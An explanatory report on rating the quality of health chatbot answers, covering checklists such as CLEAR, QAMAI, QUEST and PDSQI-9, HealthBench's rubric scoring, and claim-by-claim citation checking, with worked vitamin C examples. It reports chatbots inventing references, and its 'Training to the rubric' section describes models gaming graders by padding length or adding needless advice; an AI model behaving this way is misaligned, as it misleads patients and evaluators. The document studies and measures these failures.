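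A developer can update the model at any time, so a certificate like the HONcode seal would have to cover a particular version and its settings. The certifier would also need to review many answers as evidence.

### A chatbot answer on vitamin C

Suppose somebody with a cold asks a chatbot whether vitamin C will help and whether it is safe. The chatbot has no web search, and the user has requested references. It gives this fictional answer:

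> Adults who take vitamin C every day have slightly shorter colds, but studies disagree about whether it helps if you start taking it once you are ill (Larsen and Cho, 2023). High doses can cause stomach pain and diarrhoea (Larsen and Cho, 2023). Most colds clear up within ten days without treatment (Larsen and Cho, 2023). If you take other medicines, it's a good idea to talk to your pharmacist first.
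>
> Larsen P, Cho M. Vitamin C and the common cold: a systematic review. *Journal of Family Health*, 2023; 16: 88–97.

Suppose also that all the medical statements are correct, but the review by Larsen and Cho does not exist. A rater who follows the handbook and does not look up the review might give these scores:

| Question | Score | Reason | Is the score sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | 1 | No statement of topic or intended readers | False fail: the user set the topic |
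| 2. Achieves its aims | Skipped | Question 1 scored 1 | Follows from the false fail |
| 3. Relevance | 5 | It answers both parts of the question | Yes |
| 4. Sources | 5 | Every medical statement has a reference, with a full entry | False pass: the review does not exist |
| 5. Dates | 4 | The source has a date, but the answer does not | Follows from the false pass |
| 6. Balance | 3 | Calm tone, but only one source | Partly: there is really no source |
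| 7. Further sources | 5 | The entry is complete | Follows from the false pass |
| 8. Uncertainty | 5 | Studies disagree about starting once ill | Yes |
| 10. Benefits | 5 | Slightly shorter colds | Yes |
| 11. Risks | 5 | Stomach pain and diarrhoea | Yes |

If the rater looked up the review and could not find it, Questions 4, 5 and 7 would fall to 1 and Question 6 to perhaps 2, a loss of 12 points. If the rater also accepted the user's question as a statement of aims, Questions 1 and 2 could each score 5, a gain of nine points. The total would fall by only three points because the two errors nearly cancel out.

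## Checklists and rubrics written for AI answers

The scoring errors in the vitamin C example came from using leaflet criteria to grade a chat. Since 2023, several groups have written criteria specifically for AI-generated text.

*Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2023) proposed CLEAR, a list of five questions. *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2024) presented QAMAI, a six-item list adapted from modified DISCERN. QUEST, from *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), offers 17 qualities to choose from, collected from 142 studies. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a panel adapted PDQI-9, a list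 for rating doctors' own notes, into PDSQI-9, which is for AI summaries of patient records.

| Tool | Starting point | Keeps | Drops | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | DISCERN and other guides to health information | Evidence, clarity | Dates, balance, separate questions on benefits and risks | Accuracy, completeness, freedom from irrelevant content |
| QAMAI | Modified DISCERN | Clarity, sources, uncertainty (within completeness) | The author's credentials and reputation, balance | Accuracy, relevance, completeness, usefulness |
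| QUEST | Criteria from 142 studies of LLMs | Relevance, currency, clarity, usefulness | Authorship, funding | Consistency between answers, empathy, harm, invented content |
| PDSQI-9 | PDQI-9 | Seven items, including accuracy and thoroughness | Up-to-date, consistent | Citations, stigmatising language |

All four new tools include accuracy, which DISCERN leaves out, so raters need to know the subject or have something to check the text against.

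### CLEAR and QAMAI

CLEAR's questions cover completeness, accuracy, evidence, appropriateness (whether the text is clear and concise) and relevance, each scored from 1 to 5. Sallam and colleagues tested a draft of it with 32 health professionals, who rated eight short statements written for the test. True statements about heart attacks, COVID-19 and childhood vaccination averaged about 20 points out of 25, while the claim that smoking is harmless averaged 6.

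The scores on individual questions are less reassuring. The false smoking claim averaged only 1.4 for appropriateness, even though it is short and easy to understand. The vaccination statement cited nothing but averaged 4.2 for evidence. The raters seem to have decided whether a statement was true and scored the other questions to match. Sallam and colleagues see the five scores rising and falling together as a strength of CLEAR, but it may mean that five questions gave little more information than one.

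The question "Is the content evidence-based?" is also ambiguous, because it can mean whether supporting evidence exists or whether the answer shows it. The vitamin C answer would do well on the first reading and badly on the second.

Two of CLEAR's developers then used the final version to score four chatbots' answers to five questions. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.75 and 0.88 for three of the chatbots but only 0.35 for Microsoft Bing. The low figure is misleading, because the published averages imply that the two raters gave Bing the same mark on 22 of 25 items. Kappa was low because nearly all the marks were 5s, so the raters could have expected to match on about 82% of items by chance.

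*The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* criticises CLEAR because it was tested by a small, uniform group and not compared with other tools. Researchers still use CLEAR. In *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline* (2026), six specialists applied it with a Chinese diabetes guideline as the reference standard, which is a more reliable basis for judging accuracy than memory.

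Modified DISCERN covers a creator's certification and reputation, but Vaira and colleagues left these out of QAMAI because a chatbot has neither. No QAMAI item specifically covers benefits or risks. In May 2023 they put 30 questions on head and neck surgery to ChatGPT-4, asking it to cite its sources, and 27 surgeons rated the answers. The ICC was 0.983. This is probably for the average of all 27 surgeons' ratings, in which case the ICC for one surgeon would be about 0.68.

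The item on sources fitted worst with the other items. Vaira and colleagues found that a single underlying factor, which they interpret as the quality of the information, explained about 73% of the variation in scores for usefulness but only 20% of the variation in scores for sources. They suggest this is because ChatGPT often gave correct answers with invented references. In their sample, 30.6% of the references did not exist.

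The total score can hide this problem. An answer that scores 1 for sources and 5 on everything else gets 26 out of 30, which is "very good" on QAMAI. An answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 on everything else would get the same label, though few surgeons would find it useful. In the study, 87% of the ratings were "good" or better despite the invented references. Researchers were still using QAMAI in November 2026. For example, *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* (2026) used it alongside EQIP to grade answers about bruised lungs.

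### QUEST

Researchers using QUEST choose the qualities that suit their task rather than working from a fixed set of questions. The qualities fall into five groups: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression, safety, and trust. The journal version, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, also sets out a procedure in which evaluators train together, rate a sample, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and repeat the process until their agreement (kappa) reaches about 0.7. The paper recommends at least 130 answers and six evaluators for clinical uses, and 100 answers for patient education.

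The procedure is sensible if the final check uses new answers, because evaluators who have already discussed a set of answers will naturally agree on them. The paper's two worked cases are hypothetical, so they provide no evidence of how well evaluators agree.

In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues, 2026), five specialists used seven of the 17 qualities to rate 50 chatbot answers on bone stress injuries. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.84 for accuracy but only 0.29 for harm. Gandini and colleagues explain that harm depends on the clinical context and the specialist's judgement. The scale may also have confused the specialists, since a 5 for "harm" was the best score.

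Two studies used QUEST, but their results aren't comparable, and neither could penalise a chatbot specifically for false references. One rated seven qualities, none of which concerned sources, and removed the reference lists so that the specialists would not recognise the chatbots. *Four general‐purpose large language models*, on knee replacement, averaged ratings for 13 of QUEST's qualities into one score, but left out invented content.

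QUEST's recommendations on method overlap with those of CHART, a 2025 checklist of what researchers should disclose when reporting studies of health chatbots. CHART does not score the chatbots' answers. Tam and colleagues' review shows the need for such standards. Only 41 of the 142 studies stated that evaluators did not know where the answers came from, and 80 did not report whether they knew.

### PDSQI-9

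A summary of a patient's records is easier to check than a chatbot's answer, because the rater has the original notes. PDSQI-9's developers had three LLMs write 200 summaries and told them to make mistakes in some, so that the quality would vary. Seven physicians then rated the summaries on nine items, spending about ten minutes on each summary. The paper reports 779 summaries, which must mean 779 individual evaluations.

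The overall ICC was 0.867, which the paper calls strong, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.575, which it calls moderate. The two values are consistent because the ICC is for the average of several raters. With five raters, it corresponds to about 0.57 for one rater, almost the same as alpha.

| Item | ICC (average of five raters) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.663 |
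| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Organised | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.348 |
| Synthesised | 0.611 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.146 |

Only the item on citations exceeds Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Physicians agreed much less on accuracy, even though they had the notes. This is partly because most summaries scored 4 or 5 for accuracy, which leaves little real variation to agree on. The ninth item is a yes-or-no question about stigmatising language, and the raters were unanimous on 87% of the summaries.

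The developers also showed that PDSQI-9 separates the best summaries from the worst. This was an easy test, because GPT-4o wrote the best summaries with normal instructions, and two weaker models wrote the worst after being told to make errors.

### From scales to yes-or-no questions

Raters often disagree on a five-point scale because they draw the lines between the points differently. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Google researchers Metwally and McDuff (2025) tried to avoid this by replacing each broad question with several narrow yes-or-no questions. They call the result Precise Boolean rubrics.

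Suppose the broad question is how well an answer describes the risks of vitamin C, from 1 to 5. A rater could instead answer these:

- Does it mention stomach pain?
- Does it mention diarrhoea?
- Does it say that these effects come from high doses?
- Does it advise people who take other medicines to ask a pharmacist?

The vitamin C answer gets a yes on all four, and two raters would have little to disagree about. But splitting every question this way makes the list very long, and many items will not apply to a given answer. For the "adaptive" version, the researchers therefore gave Gemini the user's question, the chatbot's answer and one criterion at a time, and asked it whether the criterion was relevant. Raters then saw only the relevant criteria.

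Metwally and McDuff report significantly higher intraclass correlation coefficients, which measure agreement between raters, with yes-or-no questions than with five-point scales. The filter cut rating time by more than half without lowering agreement, making the yes-or-no questions faster to use than the scales.

Gemini's selection of relevant questions matched that of three medical experts 77% of the time, but agreement and average scores were similar whether Gemini or the experts did the filtering. Gemini is given the answer before it selects the questions, which could bias the selection. If an answer never mentions side effects, the filter could remove the questions about them, and the omission would not lower the answer's score.

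The researchers also tested whether the scores detect poor answers. Using data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, they had an LLM answer health questions twice, once with each person's full data and once with key results missing and an instruction to ignore personal data. An automated rater's yes-or-no scores fell clearly and consistently for the second set, but its five-point scores did not. Narrow questions can therefore detect missing personal detail, but the test did not cover false statements.

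A yes-or-no question still requires judgement if it is vague. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer "does not overstate certainty", on which two careful raters can easily disagree.

### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses yes-or-no criteria on a much larger scale. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each conversation has its own list, typically of about 11 criteria. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one example, in which an emergency physician asks about updates to the guidelines on in-hospital cardiac arrest and the reply is graded on ten criteria.

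Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points are for things a good answer should contain, and negative points are for things it should avoid. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring, which amounts to this:

score = (sum of the points for every criterion met) ÷ (sum of all the positive points available)

A physician might write these invented criteria for the question about vitamin C:

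| Criterion | Points | Met by the chatbot's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| States that daily vitamin C shortens colds only slightly | 8 | Yes |
| States that studies disagree about starting once ill | 6 | Yes |
| Names a side-effect of high doses | 5 | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 5 | No |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −7 | Yes |

The answer earns 8 + 6 + 5 − 7 = 12 of 24 possible points, or 50%. If the grader doesn't notice that the review by Larsen and Cho is invented, the score rises to 19 of 24, or 79%. A single conversation can score below zero, but a negative average over all conversations counts as zero.

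An LLM, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports the same kind of test for a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgements. It averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", a measure on which a coin toss would get about 0.5 if the two were equally common. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians' decisions, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. Matching the physicians is a modest achievement because they often disagreed.

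The test also covers only a small part of the benchmark. Physicians made these judgements on 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care. Most criteria belong to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and 85% of the criteria it applied were single-conversation ones. These may be easier to grade, since they often name a specific fact, but the agreement figures don't show whether they are.

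### Later versions and current scores

HealthBench Hard is a harder subset of the full benchmark, with 1,000 conversations, and the leading models of 2025 scored below 32% on it. In April 2026, OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, for questions from clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* lists the new benchmark's three areas as advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research.

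For comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to write answers in their specialties, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from November 2026 for its own, smaller model and two leading ones, all without extended reasoning:

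| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

Scores from different reports are only roughly comparable. *MeditronFO* used a different grader from OpenAI's, so it does not compare its results with published ones.

### One list for all questions or a list for each

A fixed list such as DISCERN or QAMAI has the same questions for every topic, so researchers can use it to compare how well a chatbot explains the risks of surgery and of drugs. They can also apply it to a new topic the same day. But a fixed list can't include the right answer for each topic, so a rater asked "Is the content accurate?" has to work out what an accurate answer would be.

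A checklist written for a specific question can require particular facts. For example, a criterion that requires the correct fasting time near the start of the answer would catch the misleading "no" that Perplexity gave on breastfeeding before a child's anaesthetic, even if the grader had no medical training. Baek and colleagues' lists for each patient helped LLM raters in a similar way.

Writing these criteria takes expert time, because an anaesthetist has to write the one on fasting and a different specialist has to write those for the next topic. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, in *Health-SCORE*, call this an obstacle to both testing and training. Their system reduces the work by selecting suitable criteria from a shared collection for each new question. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria and Google's filtered list are also compromises between the two designs.

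Specific criteria also go out of date. A criterion that gives points for saying treatment X has no known long-term side effects will reward a wrong answer from the day a trial finds some until somebody corrects the criterion. DISCERN's question about risks would not need to change.

A criterion can be wrong even when a physician has approved it. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence, and no stated reason for weighting some criteria more than others. GAPS instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, so that each can be traced to a source. This is closer to a standard based on evidence, but it works only where a good, current guideline exists.

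Adding up points also lets an answer's strengths offset its faults, as happens with DISCERN totals. In the vitamin C example, the answer could regain the points lost for an invented source by naming a side-effect and explaining that studies disagree. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, limits such trade-offs with a threshold. An answer must cover enough of the criteria together, so a high mark on a few is not sufficient.

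### Training to the rubric

Developers use rubrics to improve models as well as to test them. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that researchers turn this feedback into rubrics for measuring the models. Yang and colleagues use their rubrics directly in training. But a model rewarded for meeting criteria may learn whatever makes the grader answer yes. If many criteria give points for advising people to see a doctor, a model can add that advice to every answer, even for trivial complaints. *Does the Citation Matter?* includes a separate analysis that omits the criteria on seeking care, which helps check for this problem.

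Length is another easy way to gain points, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts each score for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (number of characters − 2,000)

Here c is 0.0000294, so an answer of 4,400 characters loses about 7 points out of 100. The KMed report applies the same formula to HealthBench Hard with a larger c of 0.0000784.

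Adjusting for answer length reverses one of the report's comparisons. On HealthBench Hard, answers averaged about 4,100 characters for KMed-31B, the smaller model, and about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjusted scores are 25 for KMed-31B and 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Working backwards from these gives unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39.

This is evidence that the scoring can reward long answers, but not that training on rubrics made KMed-31B's answers long. Some of the extra text may be useful to a patient. The formula penalises a necessary warning as much as padding, and it gives a bonus to any answer under 2,000 characters.

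There is also evidence that AI answers have improved in ways that go beyond meeting more criteria. OpenAI had one group of physicians write answers to health questions and another group compare them with its models' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the second group rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models. However, OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the reviewers considered qualities, such as completeness and communication, that also earn points under its rubrics.

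Other remedies change the criteria. Criteria that subtract points discourage a model from adding doubtful statements in the hope that one will earn credit. ExecRubrics proposes criteria that software can check with tools, so grading depends less on how a grader interprets the wording. Neither change helps if the criteria give points for the wrong things.

A more direct test has one group of physicians write the criteria used to train a model and a second group write the criteria used to judge it. The second group has never seen the first group's criteria and writes its own for a new set of questions. If the trained model's score rises by 20 points on the first group's criteria and by 18 on the second's, most of the improvement is real. If the score rises by only 2 points on the second group's criteria, the model has mainly learned how the first group phrases things.

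## Grading an AI answer claim by claim

An evidential standard specifies what support a claim needs to be acceptable. For example, a hospital might require every statement about a treatment's effect to cite a systematic review that supports it. DISCERN cannot show that an answer meets such a standard, because it gives one score for the sources of the whole text and its raters never open those sources. An answer can therefore score well even if one of its ten statements has no support. To certify support, a checklist has to make raters assess each claim separately and check it against sources outside the text.

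The procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Drop the claims that need no support.
3. Look for a source for each remaining claim.
4. Confirm that the source exists.
5. Read the source to see whether it supports the claim.
6. Judge whether the source is strong enough and current.
7. Compare the claim's wording with the strength of the evidence.

### Where claim splitting comes from

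Later methods build on the version of claim splitting that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied to AI-written biographies. Three AI systems wrote about 183 people. The researchers split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human checkers compared every fact with English Wikipedia. The score is

FActScore = (facts that Wikipedia supports) ÷ (all facts in the answer)

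The average biography contained 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system. A sentence was too large a unit to grade, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71%. When two people checked the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them.

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions fit biographies fairly well but not medical answers, because trials conflict and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date of discovery.

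Min and colleagues also had software estimate the score, and their best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human result. The score is the share of facts that are supported, so it can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If software wrongly passes ten facts out of 100 and wrongly fails ten others, the score is exactly right despite 20 wrong verdicts. This matters for a patient who acts on one claim and needs the verdict on that claim to be correct.

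### Splitting and sorting

An LLM usually splits the answer into claims, and it rarely distorts the answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, for example because they used "it" instead of naming the subject.

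None of those answers came from a medical data set, and medical claims depend heavily on qualifiers such as dose, age and illness. If the splitter turns "vitamin C prevents colds in soldiers training in the Arctic" into "vitamin C prevents colds", the checker will judge a claim that the answer didn't make. *TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this by attaching qualifiers to each extracted fact. Its two automatic judges found few misused qualifiers but disagreed about which kinds of error had occurred.

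*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the LLM to split an answer into claims that keep dates, quantities and negation but omit hedges. Omitting hedges is harmless if the checker only needs to know whether a source supports the claim. But in the last step, the checker can no longer tell whether the answer was suitably cautious, because "vitamin C may shorten colds" has become "vitamin C shortens colds".

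Splitting an answer into too few claims also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers tend to accept a statement with several parts when they have evidence for only some of those parts. One claim in a medical test set was that four therapies reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but its source covered only two of them.

Some statements need no source. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that counting examples and hypotheticals as claims would penalise an answer unfairly. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They set aside 9% of the claims, such as opinions, because these could not be judged true or false. Advice can be harder to sort. "Ask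 your pharmacist" needs no evidence, but "you don't need a doctor for this" contains a claim about risk and should be graded.

### Finding the source

Anyone can check whether a claim has a citation, but a citation may be weak evidence that the claim is supported. In Min and colleagues' study, Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Software checks whether a source exists by following its link or searching a database. The earlier figures on invented references come from checks of this kind. They can wrongly reject a real source because it is missing from the database, or wrongly accept a reference because its number is valid, even though the number leads to a different paper.

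Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Med-V1*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions using seven citation formats, then looked for each citation in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. In three formats common in medicine, 61% to 83% of the citations matched a paper, compared with 45% to 50% in the APA and MLA formats. The models and questions were the same, so part of the gap may come from the matching software. The researchers count every unmatched citation as fabricated, which would include any real book or web page that PubMed doesn't list.

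When the models cited papers only by PubMed reference number, every number matched a paper, so a checklist that only checked whether the cited paper exists would have given these citations full marks. But the paper failed to support the claim in 96% of cases for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. In one of the study's examples, a citation for a claim about skin moisturisers led to a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery.

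Citation check results also vary by type of source. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of one GPT-5 version's journal article citations passed every check, compared with 36% of its book citations. A rater should record "not found" separately from "does not exist", especially for books.

### Reading the source

The best-known test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which its developers at Stanford University describe in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The system writes questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, a Reddit forum, and a reference work for doctors. It puts the questions to a chatbot, splits the answers into statements, and has GPT-4 compare each statement with the sources cited in the answer. A statement passes if any of those sources supports it, even if that source is cited elsewhere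 in the answer.

The developers tested five models on 1,200 questions. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4's statements were unsupported. One answer stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, the opposite of its source's conclusion. Another recommended a starting charge for one type of defibrillator but cited a source that covered only a different type. A rater who checked only whether the source was on the right topic would probably pass both. The models date from early 2024 and are long out of date, but these kinds of error are still useful to look for.

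GPT-4's verdicts matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This comparison favours the model, because a consensus varies less than one doctor's opinion.

People also find this step hard. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators with biomedical training to compare 100 claims with the abstracts of papers, using five levels from strong contradiction to strong agreement. The annotators then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus. Their first answers had matched it on only 54, 57 and 69 of the claims. With the levels merged into three (contradicts, neutral, supports), the figures were 73, 75 and 78. All of these figures may overstate the annotators' accuracy, because each annotator helped to form the consensus.

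Niwa and colleagues report much better agreement. When two further annotators relabelled 50 claims, all the sets of labels matched on 94% of them. These annotators were given the passage that had decided the original verdict, so they did not have to find it. This suggests that a checklist should have the first rater record the exact passage behind each verdict, which makes the verdict much easier for others to check.

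The leading LLMs in Jin and colleagues' tests, including GPT-5, averaged 72% to 74% accuracy on about 14,000 pairs of claims and papers. True accuracy is probably somewhat higher. The researchers reviewed 200 errors by Med-V1, their own small model for this task, and found that about 70% were defensible or resulted from badly written claims.

The LLM's verdict also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Niwa and colleagues added the user's question and the chatbot's full answer, one open model labelled 93% of the claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. The two commercial models were much less affected. Giving the checker only the claim avoids the problem, provided the splitter has made the claim clear on its own.

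Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. In *The Long History of Vitamin C*, Hemilä and Chalker (2021) object to a published review's claim that several trials had failed to show an effect of vitamin C. The abstract of one of the cited trials reports a statistically significant difference.

Jin and colleagues looked for such errors by running Med-V1 on 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines. The model classified 54% of the cited papers as supporting the guideline's statement and 5% as contradicting it. Two people reviewed 100 of the supposed contradictions and confirmed 32. Even with that many false alarms, reading the 2,700 flagged citations is far less work than reading all 57,000.

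The remaining 41% of the guideline citations were neutral. If neutral citations count as failures, as they did in the chatbot test, 46% of the citations in human-written guidelines fail. That is close to the failure rates of 43% to 56% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ordinary citation formats. The chatbots' failure rates therefore can't be taken as the share of misleading citations. Med-V1 used only titles and abstracts, and many statements probably rest on details in the full paper.

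### Strength, date and wording

A source may exist and support a claim but still be too weak to establish it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats the strength of a source as a separate question, which depends on the study's design, date, population and institution. Med-V1 assesses none of these, so it could accept a report on a single patient as support for a claim about a treatment. A checklist can set a minimum, such as requiring controlled trials for claims about a treatment's effect.

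Grading a whole body of evidence takes experts, but sometimes an official panel has already done it. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives screening tests and other preventive care a grade from A to D, or an I if the evidence is insufficient. Johnson and Gaissmaier, in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, asked LLMs to assign these grades. The best model in 2025 matched 86% of the 142 official grades, and the best in 2026 matched 94%. Because the grades are public, the models may have memorized them, so the result does not show that they could grade new evidence.

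Whether a claim is current depends on when it is checked. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they attached a date to every verdict. The typical human error is to treat an old source as outdated. *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold* (Douglas and Hemilä, 2005) summarises 55 studies carried out over 65 years, and age alone did not make the early trials outdated. It is better to check whether a newer review or guideline has reached a different conclusion.

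For the last step, the rater can borrow the iWISE method, which places the claim and the evidence on the same scale from −3 to 3 and allows a gap of one point. If strong evidence supports a screening test (3) and the answer says only that it may help (1), the gap is 2 and the claim fails. AI answers often err towards caution in this way, although raters will mainly expect exaggeration. Johnson and Gaissmaier also asked models for advice on each type of preventive care. The best model's advice agreed with the official recommendation in 67% of cases in 2025 and 88% in 2026, and most mismatches came from avoiding a definite statement.

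An LLM did the rating in that study. Its two runs agreed closely (kappa 0.89 and 0.94), but this only tests consistency.

### Three claims about vitamin C

Suppose a chatbot makes three claims and cites the same systematic review for each, by Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker:

- Adults who take vitamin C every day have slightly shorter colds.
- Taking vitamin C every day prevents colds.
- Vitamin C halves the risk of colds in people under heavy physical stress, such as marathon runners.

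The review exists and, according to *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA*, analysed 29 trials of at least 200 mg a day. Adults' colds were 7.7% shorter, which would take about 18 hours off a ten-day cold. Vitamin C did not prevent colds in the general public, but it did in people under heavy physical stress. *High-Dose Vitamin C Supplementation as a Legitimate Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Prophylaxis in Healthy Subjects* reports that this group's risk fell by 52% in five trials with 598 participants.

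Newer work has appeared since the review, but Hemilä and Chalker (2023), in *Vitamin C reduces the severity of common colds*, still state that trials have shown shorter colds, so the first claim is not out of date. The table is based on the assumption that nothing newer has changed the other two findings.

The scores for actual strength are illustrative. A real assessment would take them from a formal grading of the trials.

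| | Shorter colds in adults | Prevents colds | Halves the risk under physical stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a source that exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source supports the claim | Yes, 7.7% shorter | No, not in the general public | Yes, 52% lower |
| Source is strong enough | Yes, a review of trials | Yes, a review of trials | Yes, a review of trials |
| Source is current | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actual strength of evidence | 2 | −2 | 1 |
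| Claimed strength | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gap | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The two failures need different corrections. The second claim needs its missing qualifier restored. A hedge would not be enough, because "may prevent colds" scores 1 and still leaves a gap of 3. The third claim matches its source but is too confident for five small trials. "May reduce the risk" would pass. The original wording would also pass if experts rated the trials as moderate evidence (2), so the verdict depends on that rating.

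### Combining the results

A reader who wants one result for the whole answer can count the supported claims or, as FActScore does, divide that count by the total number of claims. The reader can also use a veto and fail the answer if even one high-stakes claim lacks support.

Suppose Answer A makes ten claims about vitamin C. Nine have support, but the tenth, that several grams a day are safe for people with kidney disease, does not. Answer B makes five claims, and the only unsupported one is about the year chemists discovered the vitamin.

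| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 4 |
| Share | 90% | 80% |
| Veto | Fail | Pass |

Answer A has the higher sum and the higher share, although it could harm somebody. The two measures can also rank the answers differently. If Answer A had three more unsupported claims about trivial matters, its sum would still be 9, but its share would fall to 69%, below Answer B's.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had an LLM falsify the most important fact in AI answers and leave the rest almost unchanged. For questions with one right answer, the average share of supported claims fell from 83% to 77%, a small drop for such a serious error.

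The researchers also tried a veto, with an LLM deciding which claims were vital. It flagged 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained such an error, the veto would flag about 90 of them and about 405 others. Not all of the 405 would be false alarms, since the original answers also had some unsupported claims.

The stricter veto in *EvoTrustRAG* counts an answer as faulty if any claim, however minor, lacks support, so small checking errors add up. A checker that wrongly fails 5% of supported claims would fail a sound ten-claim answer 40% of the time. If the veto covered only two high-stakes claims, the checker would fail that answer about 10% of the time.

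SourceCheckup reports the share of statements that are supported and the share of answers in which every statement is supported. For GPT-4 with web search, about 70% of statements and slightly more than half of answers met these standards. If unsupported statements occurred at random, even answers with only three statements would be fully supported just 34% of the time (0.7³). Unsupported statements must therefore cluster in certain answers, which the average share doesn't show. Answers to questions from Reddit did worst, with only 30% fully supported.

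Automatic checkers may be least accurate on the claims that matter most for a veto, those that answer the question directly. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark these claims, and all six LLMs were less accurate on them than on supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three.

Having people check every claim is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid three annotators a total of about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer of 11 claims. A reasonable compromise is to let software check all the claims and report the share, and have a person check every high-stakes claim before applying the veto.

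### What claim scores miss

A claim score covers only what the answer says. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact instead of falsifying it, the average share of supported claims stayed at 83%. Because a missing claim cannot fail, the veto flagged slightly fewer of these answers than of the originals (42% versus 45%).

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure omissions by working in the other direction. They extract facts from documents on the topic, have an LLM rate the importance of each, and check which ones the answer includes:

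weighted recall = (total importance of the facts covered) ÷ (total importance of all the facts)

Suppose the list for vitamin C contains the claims that it shortens colds (importance 1), does not prevent them in the general public (1) and can cause stomach pain at high doses (0.5). An answer that includes only the first claim is fully supported, but its recall, weighted by importance, is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%.

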